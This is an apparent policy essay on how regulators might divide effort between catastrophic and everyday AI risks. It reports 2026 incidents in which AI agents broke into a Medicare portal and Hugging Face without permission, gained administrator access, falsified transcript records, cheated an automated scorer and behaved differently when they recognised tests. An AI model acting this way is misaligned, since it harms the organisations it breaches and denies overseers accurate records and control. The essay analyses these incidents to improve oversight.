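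In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. OpenAI told the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for tips from the public, and the Prime Minister's office found out nine days later. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

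| Incident | Unauthorised activity began | Organisation running the agents noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| Hugging Face | 10 July | 19 July | 9 days |
| AISI's tests | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |

Incidents like these are the most convincing warnings, because they show real safeguards failing. The organisation running the agents is usually in the best position to notice first, but victims sometimes notice before it does. Hugging Face publicly reported the intrusion on 16 July, three days before a security alert led OpenAI to its own agents, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that an OpenAI executive agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the Medicare breach might never have become known without the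 company's email.

The number of known incidents depends heavily on how hard people look. In late September, Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026) reported that at least four Australian government websites had been affected. At the hearing a few weeks later, the figure was at least five. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents and was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records for more. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites, which is reassuring only if it searched as thoroughly.

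In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Inc. Russia reports that most had not been public before. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety. A monthly count of public incidents would show a steep rise in the autumn, but much of the rise would come from incidents uncovered by searches, lawsuits and journalists.

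OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot", and one of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last one we get. The attack is strong evidence that groups of agents can get past several safeguards without being told to. It is much weaker evidence about how close the world came to a catastrophe, because the investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

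### Tests of dangerous capabilities

A capability test measures whether a system could do something dangerous, such as break into a network. If it can, that is a warning sign even if nobody has used the ability, just as a worn brake is a warning sign on a parked train. The developer normally sees the result first, along with any government institute that has early access to the model.

Developers can run these tests before they release a model, so the warning can come before any harm. But a warning is only useful if somebody will act on it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) cites a proposal for "if-then" commitments, under which a developer would shut down a model that showed a dangerous capability.

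Tests can be too reassuring. In a RAND exercise, teams played terrorists planning a biological attack, and a language model made little difference to their plans. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams would later have found a deadlier weapon or another use for the model. RAND published the study in 2024, so it covers only models that are now long out of date.

Small samples are another problem. In the AISI runs, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and five other models in none of their combined 44. By the rule of three, the true rate for those five could still be as high as about 7%, even assuming they all behave alike. The 21% is also less reliable because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used material it had left behind.

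Models can also recognise tests. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report on a post OpenAI published in December 2026, says that more capable models notice signs of an artificial setting and change their behaviour. If a model recognised half of its tests and behaved perfectly in those, a true misbehaviour rate of 10% would look like 5%. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour. In one OpenAI study, the models that reasoned most about how they were being assessed obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. These findings concern whether models behave as intended, but capability tests have a related weakness, since a model that recognised one could perform below its real ability.

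A successful attack in a test doesn't give the probability of a disaster either. AISI switched off developers' misuse filters and allowed internet access to find out the most the models could do. This setup is the right way to look for a dangerous ability, but the results don't show how often the public versions would misbehave. The setup also makes the test more dangerous. The Hugging Face attack and the AISI incident both happened during tests of hacking ability, so a regulator that requires more of these tests should also require better isolation.

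### What developers' own records contain

A developer's records can contain a warning long before anyone outside the company could notice one. These records include transcripts of what AI agents did, the reasoning the agents wrote out, security alerts and trends during training.

OpenAI's timeline of the July attack on Hugging Face shows that warning signs appeared about two months earlier, though nobody outside the company could have used them. On 12 May, an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file. On 26 May, an agent reached the internet without permission. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to an internal service, and by 4 July their activity had crashed it. A team at OpenAI had noticed some of the agents' behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled the crash did not understand what the agents had been doing. The company repaired the service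 and restarted its tests, and the attack began within days.

OpenAI later found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. These increases might have served as an early warning, but OpenAI found them using monitoring it had improved with what it learned from the attack. To find out whether the monitor would have been useful in May, someone would have to run it on many harmless training runs and count the false alarms.

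The records can also be wrong. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues had. The cases they found were small and obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They had six days at OpenAI's offices, too little time to read everything themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack.

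Outsiders see only what the developer agrees to show them. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, none of which covered how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to cover both, which could take weeks or months. In November OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations, including METR, deeper access to its models, code and monitoring systems. But one of them, Apollo Research, may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons.

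Voluntary disclosure has been patchy. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September, includes six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months and a policy for future reports. But OpenAI publicly discussed what it called the "wiki incident" only after Reuters had reported it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. OpenAI said this was because the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

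### Why a nuclear-style calculation fails

Nuclear analysts can estimate how likely a near miss was to lead to core damage because they know most of the paths to such damage, reactors change slowly, and plants report nearly all important failures. AI regulators have these advantages to a lesser degree, if at all.

Early warning signs can show only the start of a path to catastrophe. Suppose developers run 1,000 tests of agents a year. In 1 test in 10 the agent tries to act outside the test, isolation fails to stop 1 in 10 of these attempts, and monitoring misses half of the agents that get out. That leaves five uncontrolled agents a year. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the rate is 1 in 200 a year, the same as hazard C. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance, the rate is 1 in 20,000 a year. Testers can measure the first three rates, but the result depends just as much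 on the chance that an uncontrolled agent causes a catastrophe, and nobody knows what else would have to go wrong after an agent got out.

The systems also change so fast that years of safe tests with weaker models are poor evidence about stronger ones. Copies of one research model made up about 95% of the agents in the July attack, and OpenAI had begun the relevant training only in May or June. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

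Reporting is far from complete, as the 80 incidents in California's lawsuit suggest. A regulator that knew half of all incidents were hidden could double its count, but it doesn't know whether the hidden share is 10% or 90%. The worst incidents may also be the ones that developers most want to hide.

A regulator can compare two safeguards on the same path to catastrophe without knowing the absolute rate of catastrophe. In the example, halving the share of agents that get past isolation halves that rate, whether it is 1 in 200 or 1 in 20,000. This assumes that the disaster would follow that path, and that the next model isn't so much more dangerous that it cancels the gain. The regulator still needs the absolute rate to divide its budget between AI catastrophes and routine harms.

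The incidents also share causes. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its hacking test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the July attack came from those 198. At AISI, mistaken instructions in some runs made the task appear unsolvable within the rules, though agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. In both places, monitoring was too slow to stop the agents as they acted. An inspector could check any developer for impossible tasks and missing live monitoring, and could measure how long staff take to notice a staged escape.

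### Scenarios priced by underwriters

The nuclear method covers paths that analysts already know, and Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to find others. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. A team writes detailed scenarios to move events from the unimagined group to the imagined one. Insurance underwriters, who estimate risks for a living, then give each scenario a probability and a size of loss. Officials combine the results, and the process repeats.

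The idea has a precedent. In 2024, the US government's terrorism insurance programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive material over Atlanta. No such attack had happened, but insurers could still work out which nearby buildings and workers they covered.

The simplest mathematical version is one that insurers already use. The total loss by time t is

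X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of disasters so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. For AI, the underwriters would have to supply both the rate of disasters and the size of the losses for events that have never happened.

Carpenter and colleagues support the proposal with a mathematical model, not a trial. They argue that under reasonable assumptions the process gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than past events alone. That is plausible, since there have been no AI catastrophes and an agency that looks only at past ones will estimate a risk of zero. But the improvement depends on whether underwriters can judge the scenarios. Insurers in the Atlanta exercise knew what a bomb does to a building, but they have no comparable knowledge of what thousands of cooperating AI agents could do to a power grid.

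Carpenter and colleagues want detailed scenarios with clear causes and possible remedies, because they are easier to assess and more useful for prevention. But vivid detail tends to make a scenario seem more likely than it is. A scenario that needs five things to go wrong, each with an even chance, has a probability of only about 3%. Keeping the scenario writers separate from the underwriters, as the proposal recommends, should reduce this problem. The underwriters also have to avoid adding up several versions of the same disaster, which would exaggerate the total as badly as double-counting near-misses does.

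An agency could roughly estimate how many scenarios it has missed by having two teams list them separately. Suppose each team lists 20 scenarios and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, so its 20 may be about half of all that exist. That would put the total at about 40, of which the two teams have found 30. The true number is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to imagine and overlook the same things.

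Scenarios could be useful even if estimates of their probability are poor. An agency could look in real incidents for steps that appear in many scenarios, such as an AI agent getting out of a test unnoticed.

### Continual estimates of risk

Another proposal would update the estimate as an AI system operates. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define risk as expected harm and divide it approximately into three parts:

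R ≈ R(data) + R(hardware) + R(model)

Their program predicts how the system will interact with its surroundings and measures how far the actual behaviour differs from the prediction. It then infers which of the three parts might explain the difference, updates its estimates, and can restrict the system's use of the suspect part. For example, if a customer-service system began giving strange answers after an update, the program might raise its estimate for the model and switch to an older one.

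Under stated assumptions, Banerjee and Raju prove results about how quickly the program detects a problem, how often it gives false alarms and whether risk stays within a set budget. The program never directly observes the expected harm or the probabilities and losses behind it. It infers hidden risk levels from behaviour, starting from ratings that people assign to each part. People could correct those ratings against the number of injuries if the harm were frequent, but for a catastrophe that has never happened, the scale of the estimate would still come largely from the starting ratings, as it did for the regulator who tried to learn C's rate from quiet years.

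Banerjee and Raju call their three-part division a first approximation. It leaves out human oversight, outside tools and interactions between AI systems, though they say users could add these. The omitted parts would have been the most important ones for the July attack. Each agent's data, hardware and model could have looked normal while the danger came from hundreds of agents working together. A program that learns from behaviour could also learn from records that agents had falsified.

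CENTRY's approach therefore seems better suited to detecting that a system has changed than to estimating the chance of a disaster. Detecting changes could still be valuable, since slow detection was a problem in all three 2026 incidents.

### What the law makes developers report

Mandatory reporting could make the record of incidents more complete. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines. Two US states have also passed laws that require reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) summarises the duties under California's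 law.

| Rules | What developers must report | To whom | How fast | Do near-misses count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Incidents that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | No |
| EU code of practice | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model | The same | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for security breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | Only some security breaches |
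| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen models or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer to defeat safety controls | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Only deception of the developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same events as in California | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Largely as in California |

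Most of these duties begin only after someone has been hurt, which is too late for precursor analysis. The 2026 incidents killed nobody. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply to OpenAI's hack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considers the narrow scope a mistake. The clause on deception comes closest to applying. Agents in the July attack falsified records, but the reasoning Wijk and colleagues read was about fooling an automated scorer, not OpenAI's staff, so a developer could argue that the clause didn't apply.

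OpenAI has since asked California to go further, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information. Such a rule would cover events like the Hugging Face attack. It would probably not cover the notes that agents left for one another in May, which were an earlier and less damaging warning. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state a summary every three months of the risks from their internal use of models, and a regulator could ask them to include such precursors.

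Short reporting deadlines help less than they appear to, because the deadline in California's SB 53 starts when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach and another 29 to report it. If SB 53 had covered the breach, its 15-day limit would have cut the total from as many as 83 days to 69, and New York's 72-hour limit would have cut it to 57. A duty to search for incidents would have saved more time than either deadline.

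The penalties are also small. A large developer that fails to report an incident in California faces a fine of up to $1 million, about as much as OpenAI was spending on its search every two days. If the state has a 1 in 10 chance of finding a hidden incident, then by the same reasoning as for fines on hidden safety faults, a developer saves money by reporting only if publicity about the incident would cost it less than about $111,000. With a 9 in 10 chance of discovery, the limit would be $9 million. SB 53's protection for employees who disclose dangers may therefore increase reporting more than a moderately larger fine would, because employees are most likely to know about a hidden incident.

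Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect how California carries out its law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. Australia, which plans an AI safety law for 2027, is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI told the parliamentary inquiry that it would welcome this. The Medicare case suggests that developers should also have to warn the organisation whose systems their agents have entered, and to confirm that someone there has read the warning. A report to an emergency office in California would not have told the Australian agency that its portal was open to attack.

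## How do those who oversee AI divide their effort today?

Governments have to read the incident reports that these laws require and decide how to respond. They also have to deal with everyday AI harms, such as hiring software that unfairly rejects applicants. They have given the two kinds of work to different offices, under separate laws that take effect on different dates, so timetables and staff numbers show their priorities more clearly than any single budget.

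### The EU's two timetables

Most of the uses of AI that the EU's AI Act calls "high-risk" pose routine risks, because each mistake harms one person and many mistakes happen every year. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists hiring, credit scoring, insurance pricing, education and policing among these uses. The list also includes critical infrastructure, where a failure could be catastrophic. The Act has separate duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it treats as a source of *systemic risk*. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that these developers must address dangers such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights.

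| Part of the Act | Examples | Main enforcer | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Social scoring, manipulation, intimate images made without consent | National authorities and the EU's AI Office | February 2025, or December 2026 for intimate images |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | The models behind the best-known chatbots | AI Office | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
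| High-risk uses | Hiring, credit scoring | Mostly national authorities | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Medical devices, toys, lifts | Mostly national authorities | August 2028 |

The EU can therefore fine a developer for poor control of catastrophic risks 16 months before the high-risk rules reach hiring software. It didn't plan this gap, since under the original timetable, described in National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the first high-risk rules would also have started in August 2026. Legislators postponed them for reasons unrelated to which harms are worse. Technical standards were late, and member states were slow to set up their national authorities.

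The delay will affect some products for much longer than 16 months. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, except for systems meant for public authorities. A company that starts selling a hiring program in November 2027 could keep it outside the rules for years, although ordinary discrimination law would still apply. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that firms adapt to risk categories by designing products to fit the rules without making them much safer. Paz gives no data on how often this happens, but the exemption gives sellers a reason to release products before the rules take effect.

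The EU's maximum fines are higher for the harms people can already see. A company that breaks the ban on AI-made intimate images can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide turnover, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* reports. A developer that neglects systemic risk can be fined up to 3%. One possible reason is that a banned product is easy to define, while people can reasonably disagree about whether a developer's precautions against a disaster were good enough.

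### A few dozen people in Brussels

The European Commission's AI Office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, gave these figures in a reply to a member of the European Parliament, as reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work*. Press counts of the unit in July were slightly lower, at 36 in Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) and 37 in tportal's Croatian report *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*.

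The unit has had trouble recruiting, and it had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report, says the work will probably need more than 150 people, but the EU's rigid pay scales make it hard to compete with AI companies. In early 2024, member states also questioned the Commission's plan to fund the AI Office by rearranging an existing digital budget (Kroet, 2024, *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*).

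Over 40 people out of 140 is nearly 30%, but that figure doesn't measure how much of its effort the EU spends on catastrophic AI risks. The European Commission lists six units in the office, and some of them promote AI rather than police it. The safety unit also deals with manipulation, which may be a routine risk. And the count leaves out the national authorities in 27 countries that will do most of the work on high-risk uses.

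The office's first formal letters give another view of its priorities. In late August 2026 it asked some leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The larger number of letters about training data doesn't show that copyright was the main concern, because an official can quickly check whether a company has published a summary, while judging its precautions against a biological attack could take months.

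By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about that year's incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It wanted to know how many there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. It was also asking about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

### Britain and the United States

Britain has put its specialists almost entirely on severe risks. When the government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which fall to existing bodies such as the data protection and equality regulators. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that AISI began with £100 million, more than twice the EU AI Office's €46.5 million. An opinion article in the European Business Review put AISI's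 staff at over 150, "focused only on safeguarding advanced AI". But AISI has no law to enforce. It can test a model and publish a warning, while the smaller AI Office can fine the developer or order the model off the market.

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models with developers' cooperation and concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, can punish companies. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. FTC investigations are normally confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many staff are working on this one or how much of it concerns catastrophic risks.

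States and cities have divided the work by passing separate laws for routine and catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal mainly with catastrophic risks from the largest developers. Since 2023, a New York City law has required employers to have their hiring software audited for bias every year. A state that pays for investigators under both kinds of law will have to weigh one danger against the other, which legislators did not have to do when they wrote these laws.

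### Harms that people already suffer

Many critics think governments already give too much attention to catastrophe. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter* that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored the harm companies were already doing, for example by exploiting workers and concentrating power.

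Their side mainly argues that present harms are certain, that regulators can measure them, and that they fall mostly on people with little power to avoid them. It also argues that talk of catastrophe diverts attention from these harms, and may suit companies that would rather discuss a future disaster than their current products. The same worry has appeared in Brussels. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who now co-chairs a forum that advises on the AI Act, warned in Dagens PS that the Commission must resist putting all its enforcement resources into cybersecurity and loss of control. She said headlines should not steer enforcement.

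The first argument is clearly right. Kolt, a legal scholar who wants more work on catastrophic risks, accepts that AI has already caused grave harm. His paper *Algorithmic Black Swans* cites racially biased tools for predicting reoffending and medical chatbots that encouraged self-harm.

The harm AI causes is hard to measure. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recorded about 4,600 AI incidents and hazards in 2025, up from about 2,700 in 2024, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). But the OECD collects them from news reports, so the total also rises when journalists take more interest in AI. Even a reliable count may not reveal the cause. In South Korea, employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and 268,000 of those jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. The Bank of Korea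 could not tell how many of them AI had eliminated.

Regulators and researchers can often overcome this by running an experiment. In one with nearly 1,000 high-school students, those who had practised maths with an AI tutor that could supply answers later scored about 17% lower in exams taken without the tutor than students who had never used it. A regulator could test hiring software in a similar way by submitting 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. If the software shortlisted 300 of the men and 250 of the women, the gap of 50 would be about two and a half times the typical chance variation, and the regulator would have good evidence of bias within weeks. It could then order a change and repeat the test, but no such test exists for hazard C.

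Hiring software is easy to test for unfairness, which is a good reason for regulators to spend some money on testing it. But that doesn't show that unfair hiring does more harm than a catastrophe would, or that the next £1 million would do more good there than if spent on preventing catastrophes.

### Harms that may come without warning

People who want more work on catastrophic risks reply that some disasters can't be undone. If a regulator waits for evidence as good as that for biased hiring software, it may come only from the disaster itself. In Brussels, Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI wants regulators to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and not to wait for a major incident. She expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

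Kolt calls large, unexpected disasters caused by AI "algorithmic black swans", after the writer Nassim Taleb's term for extreme events that are hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. He thinks companies will do too little to prevent such disasters because they are racing one another and won't bear most of the harm. He found that the laws American and European officials were then proposing did too little about general-purpose systems, the spread and misuse of AI, and damage to social and political institutions.

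His five principles for regulators are to anticipate large-scale harm, use a varied set of measures, prefer measures they can scale up, keep experimenting, and give more weight to the worst outcomes when comparing costs and benefits.

Using a variety of measures helps only if they don't share a weakness. If a government test and an insurer's review both rely on results from the developer's own safety team, both will miss whatever that team misses.

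Kolt's last principle is harder to accept, because giving extra weight to deaths from C raises the average number of deaths. Anyone who wants to give a particular AI disaster extra weight should have to show that society could never repair the damage.

His criticism of the EU is partly out of date because he wrote when the AI Act was still a proposal aimed mostly at immediate risks. The final Act also covers general-purpose models, and the EU began enforcing the rules for those models while the rules for hiring and credit were still on hold.

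### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one version of the claim that catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They published their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, some read about immediate problems such as discrimination and misinformation, and some read about benefits. The researchers then asked them how worried they were about various risks.

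The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

With such a large sample, the experiments could have detected even a fairly small distraction effect. They are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying more about one danger means worrying less about another. But they measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, while critics are mostly concerned about years of news coverage and about what governments, companies and funders do. Unlike public worry, an inspector's time is fixed, so hours spent on bioweapons can't be spent on bias. To find out whether catastrophic risks are crowding out routine ones inside a regulator, a researcher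 would need to compare its staff assignments before and after it took on the new work. Researchers will be able to do this in the EU once national authorities begin enforcing the high-risk rules.

### Small harms that add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks the two sides separate routine and catastrophic risks too sharply. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), she distinguishes a *decisive* catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from an *accumulative* one. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms (manipulation, surveillance, insecure software, lost jobs) gradually weaken a society's institutions, until the society collapses after a shock it could once have survived.

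For example, years of convincing fake videos might lead people to distrust official announcements. If a cyberattack then cut off a city's electricity and contaminated its water, many people might ignore a warning not to drink it. The videos would not have killed anyone by themselves, but they would have removed a safeguard.

If she is right, some of the work on routine harms also prevents catastrophes, so Lázaro Cabrera and Touzet disagree less than they seem to. But she doesn't show which small harms matter in this way, and almost any harm could be made part of a story about collapse. Treating every small harm as a step towards catastrophe would be similar to the mistake safety managers made when they assumed that fewer slips at a refinery meant fewer explosions. A regulator can ask which safeguard each AI harm weakens, as an inspector can with a missing handrail. Fake emergency announcements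 clearly weaken one. Unfairly refusing someone a car loan is an injustice, but its connection to any catastrophe is much more remote.

### Preparing without knowing the odds

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), doubt that anyone can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it. They also expect AI to change society gradually, over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They therefore recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong. They prefer this to restricting who can have powerful models, partly because such restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and fail badly if one model leaks.

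Much of the work they have in mind happens outside AI companies. An email provider can block fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them, and a hospital that repairs its software is better protected against human criminals and runaway AI agents.

In the two-hazard example, a shared precaution is a better investment than specialised work if it is more than half as effective against each hazard. This assumes the agency has already split its budget in the best way, so that the next unit of money prevents about 3.2 deaths a year whether it goes to R or C. A shared precaution that is 60% as effective as specialised work would prevent about 1.9 deaths a year from each hazard, or 3.8 in total. At 40%, it would prevent only about 2.6 in total. An agency unsure of C's rate has another reason to choose the shared precaution, since the lives it saves from R don't depend on the estimate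 for C.

Resilience helps least against the disasters that most worry its critics. Backups and trained emergency crews help a society recover from a blackout, but they can't help if a disaster kills everyone. Preparation also takes time. If a new model can find thousands of software flaws in a week and hospitals need a year to fix them, restricting the model for that year may make resilience possible.

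### What 272 experts expected

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. In September 2025, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk in their field over the next five years. They did this once assuming no new precautions and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective ones. In two later rounds, they saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could change their own. This procedure is called a *Delphi study*, and 214 experts completed all three rounds.

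Without new precautions, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With precautions, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. The last three are mostly the slow kind of danger that Kasirzadeh describes.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 without new precautions (95% interval) | With pragmatic precautions |
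|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (17–26%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15–28%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12–25%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% (12–22%) | 7% |

"Catastrophic" covers a wide range here. It could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. At the $9 million that Viscusi and Zeckhauser put on each expected death prevented, preventing a million deaths would be worth $9 trillion, 90 times the financial threshold. A loss of $100 billion is equivalent to about 11,000 deaths, roughly the size of hazard C. Since experts judged harm over five years, some may also have counted a risk as catastrophic if it did $20 billion of damage every year without any single disaster.

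The percentages also look high when taken together. If each of 18 risks has a 10% chance of turning catastrophic within five years, the expected number that do is 1.8, whether or not the risks are linked. Some of that total is double counting, because an attack with an AI-designed virus could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn against inferring from these figures that it is high.

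The way Saeri and colleagues recruited experts may also have raised their figures. Of 826 people they invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey, and other experts put themselves forward. People who worry about AI are probably more likely to accept an invitation or volunteer. Experts judged severity only for risks in their own field, so each average comes from 34 to 163 people who had chosen to work on that risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. They report that their figures are broadly consistent with those from forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which allows for up to a tenfold difference.

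An error that large would greatly change how the agency should divide its budget. If C had a 10% chance of happening in five years, its rate would be about 1 in 48 a year, and the agency should give it 9.1 of its ten units. If the true chance were 1%, C should get 1.3. The narrow intervals in the table don't rule out such an error, because they reflect only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not a mistake that most of the experts share.

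The study is still good evidence that many people who work on these risks take them seriously, and a regulator who assumed a probability of zero would need to explain why they are all wrong. The drop between the two columns may be the most useful result, since a budget should depend on what precautions can achieve. The figure for competition between developers drops by about ten percentage points, as much as the figure for dangerous capabilities. But the experts may have imagined very different precautions, and nobody asked them what those would cost.

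### Ranking by urgency and consequence

In November 2026 the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, proposed a way to set priorities without estimating probabilities. Its working group, led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, places each situation on a grid by urgency and potential consequence. *Urgency* depends on how much harm is already happening, how fast it can spread and how little time there is to intervene. *Potential consequence* depends on how far the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it.

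| | Local effects | Widespread or lasting effects |
|---|---|---|
| **More urgent** | Respond quickly and contain the harm | Test before release and keep the means to intervene |
| **Less urgent** | Manage routinely and review from time to time | Monitor for years and adjust early |

Fraud with cloned voices is urgent because it is already happening, criminals can copy the method cheaply, and a victim may send money within minutes. Since April 2025 the FBI has recorded campaigns that used AI-generated voices to impersonate senior American officials. But each case usually harms one person or company, and banks can sometimes recover the money. This fraud therefore belongs in the top left of the grid. The regulator should make fraud easy to report, get phone companies and banks to share warnings, and help victims.

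A group of AI agents that escapes its developer's control scores lower than fraud on the first test of urgency, because the incidents of 2026 did limited damage. It scores high on the other two, because hundreds of copies of an agent can act at once and may do their damage before anybody notices. The effects could cross borders and be impossible to reverse. This risk therefore belongs in the top right, where the developer should test for dangerous abilities before release, decide in advance which results would delay the release, and make sure that people can shut the system down.

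The grid's advice is sensible in both cases and shows that the two risks need different kinds of work. But the working group doesn't explain how to combine the three tests of urgency, so an official who cared mostly about harm already happening could move runaway agents to the bottom right, where the advice is to monitor for years. That suits a slow change in employment, but it would be a dangerous way to handle agents that can break into a company over a weekend.

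The grid also leaves out probability and cost. Two irreversible disasters could fall in the same box even if one has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year and the other 1 in 2 million. An official could use the grid to decide that R needs quick responses and C needs safeguards in advance, but still not know how many of the ten units to give each.

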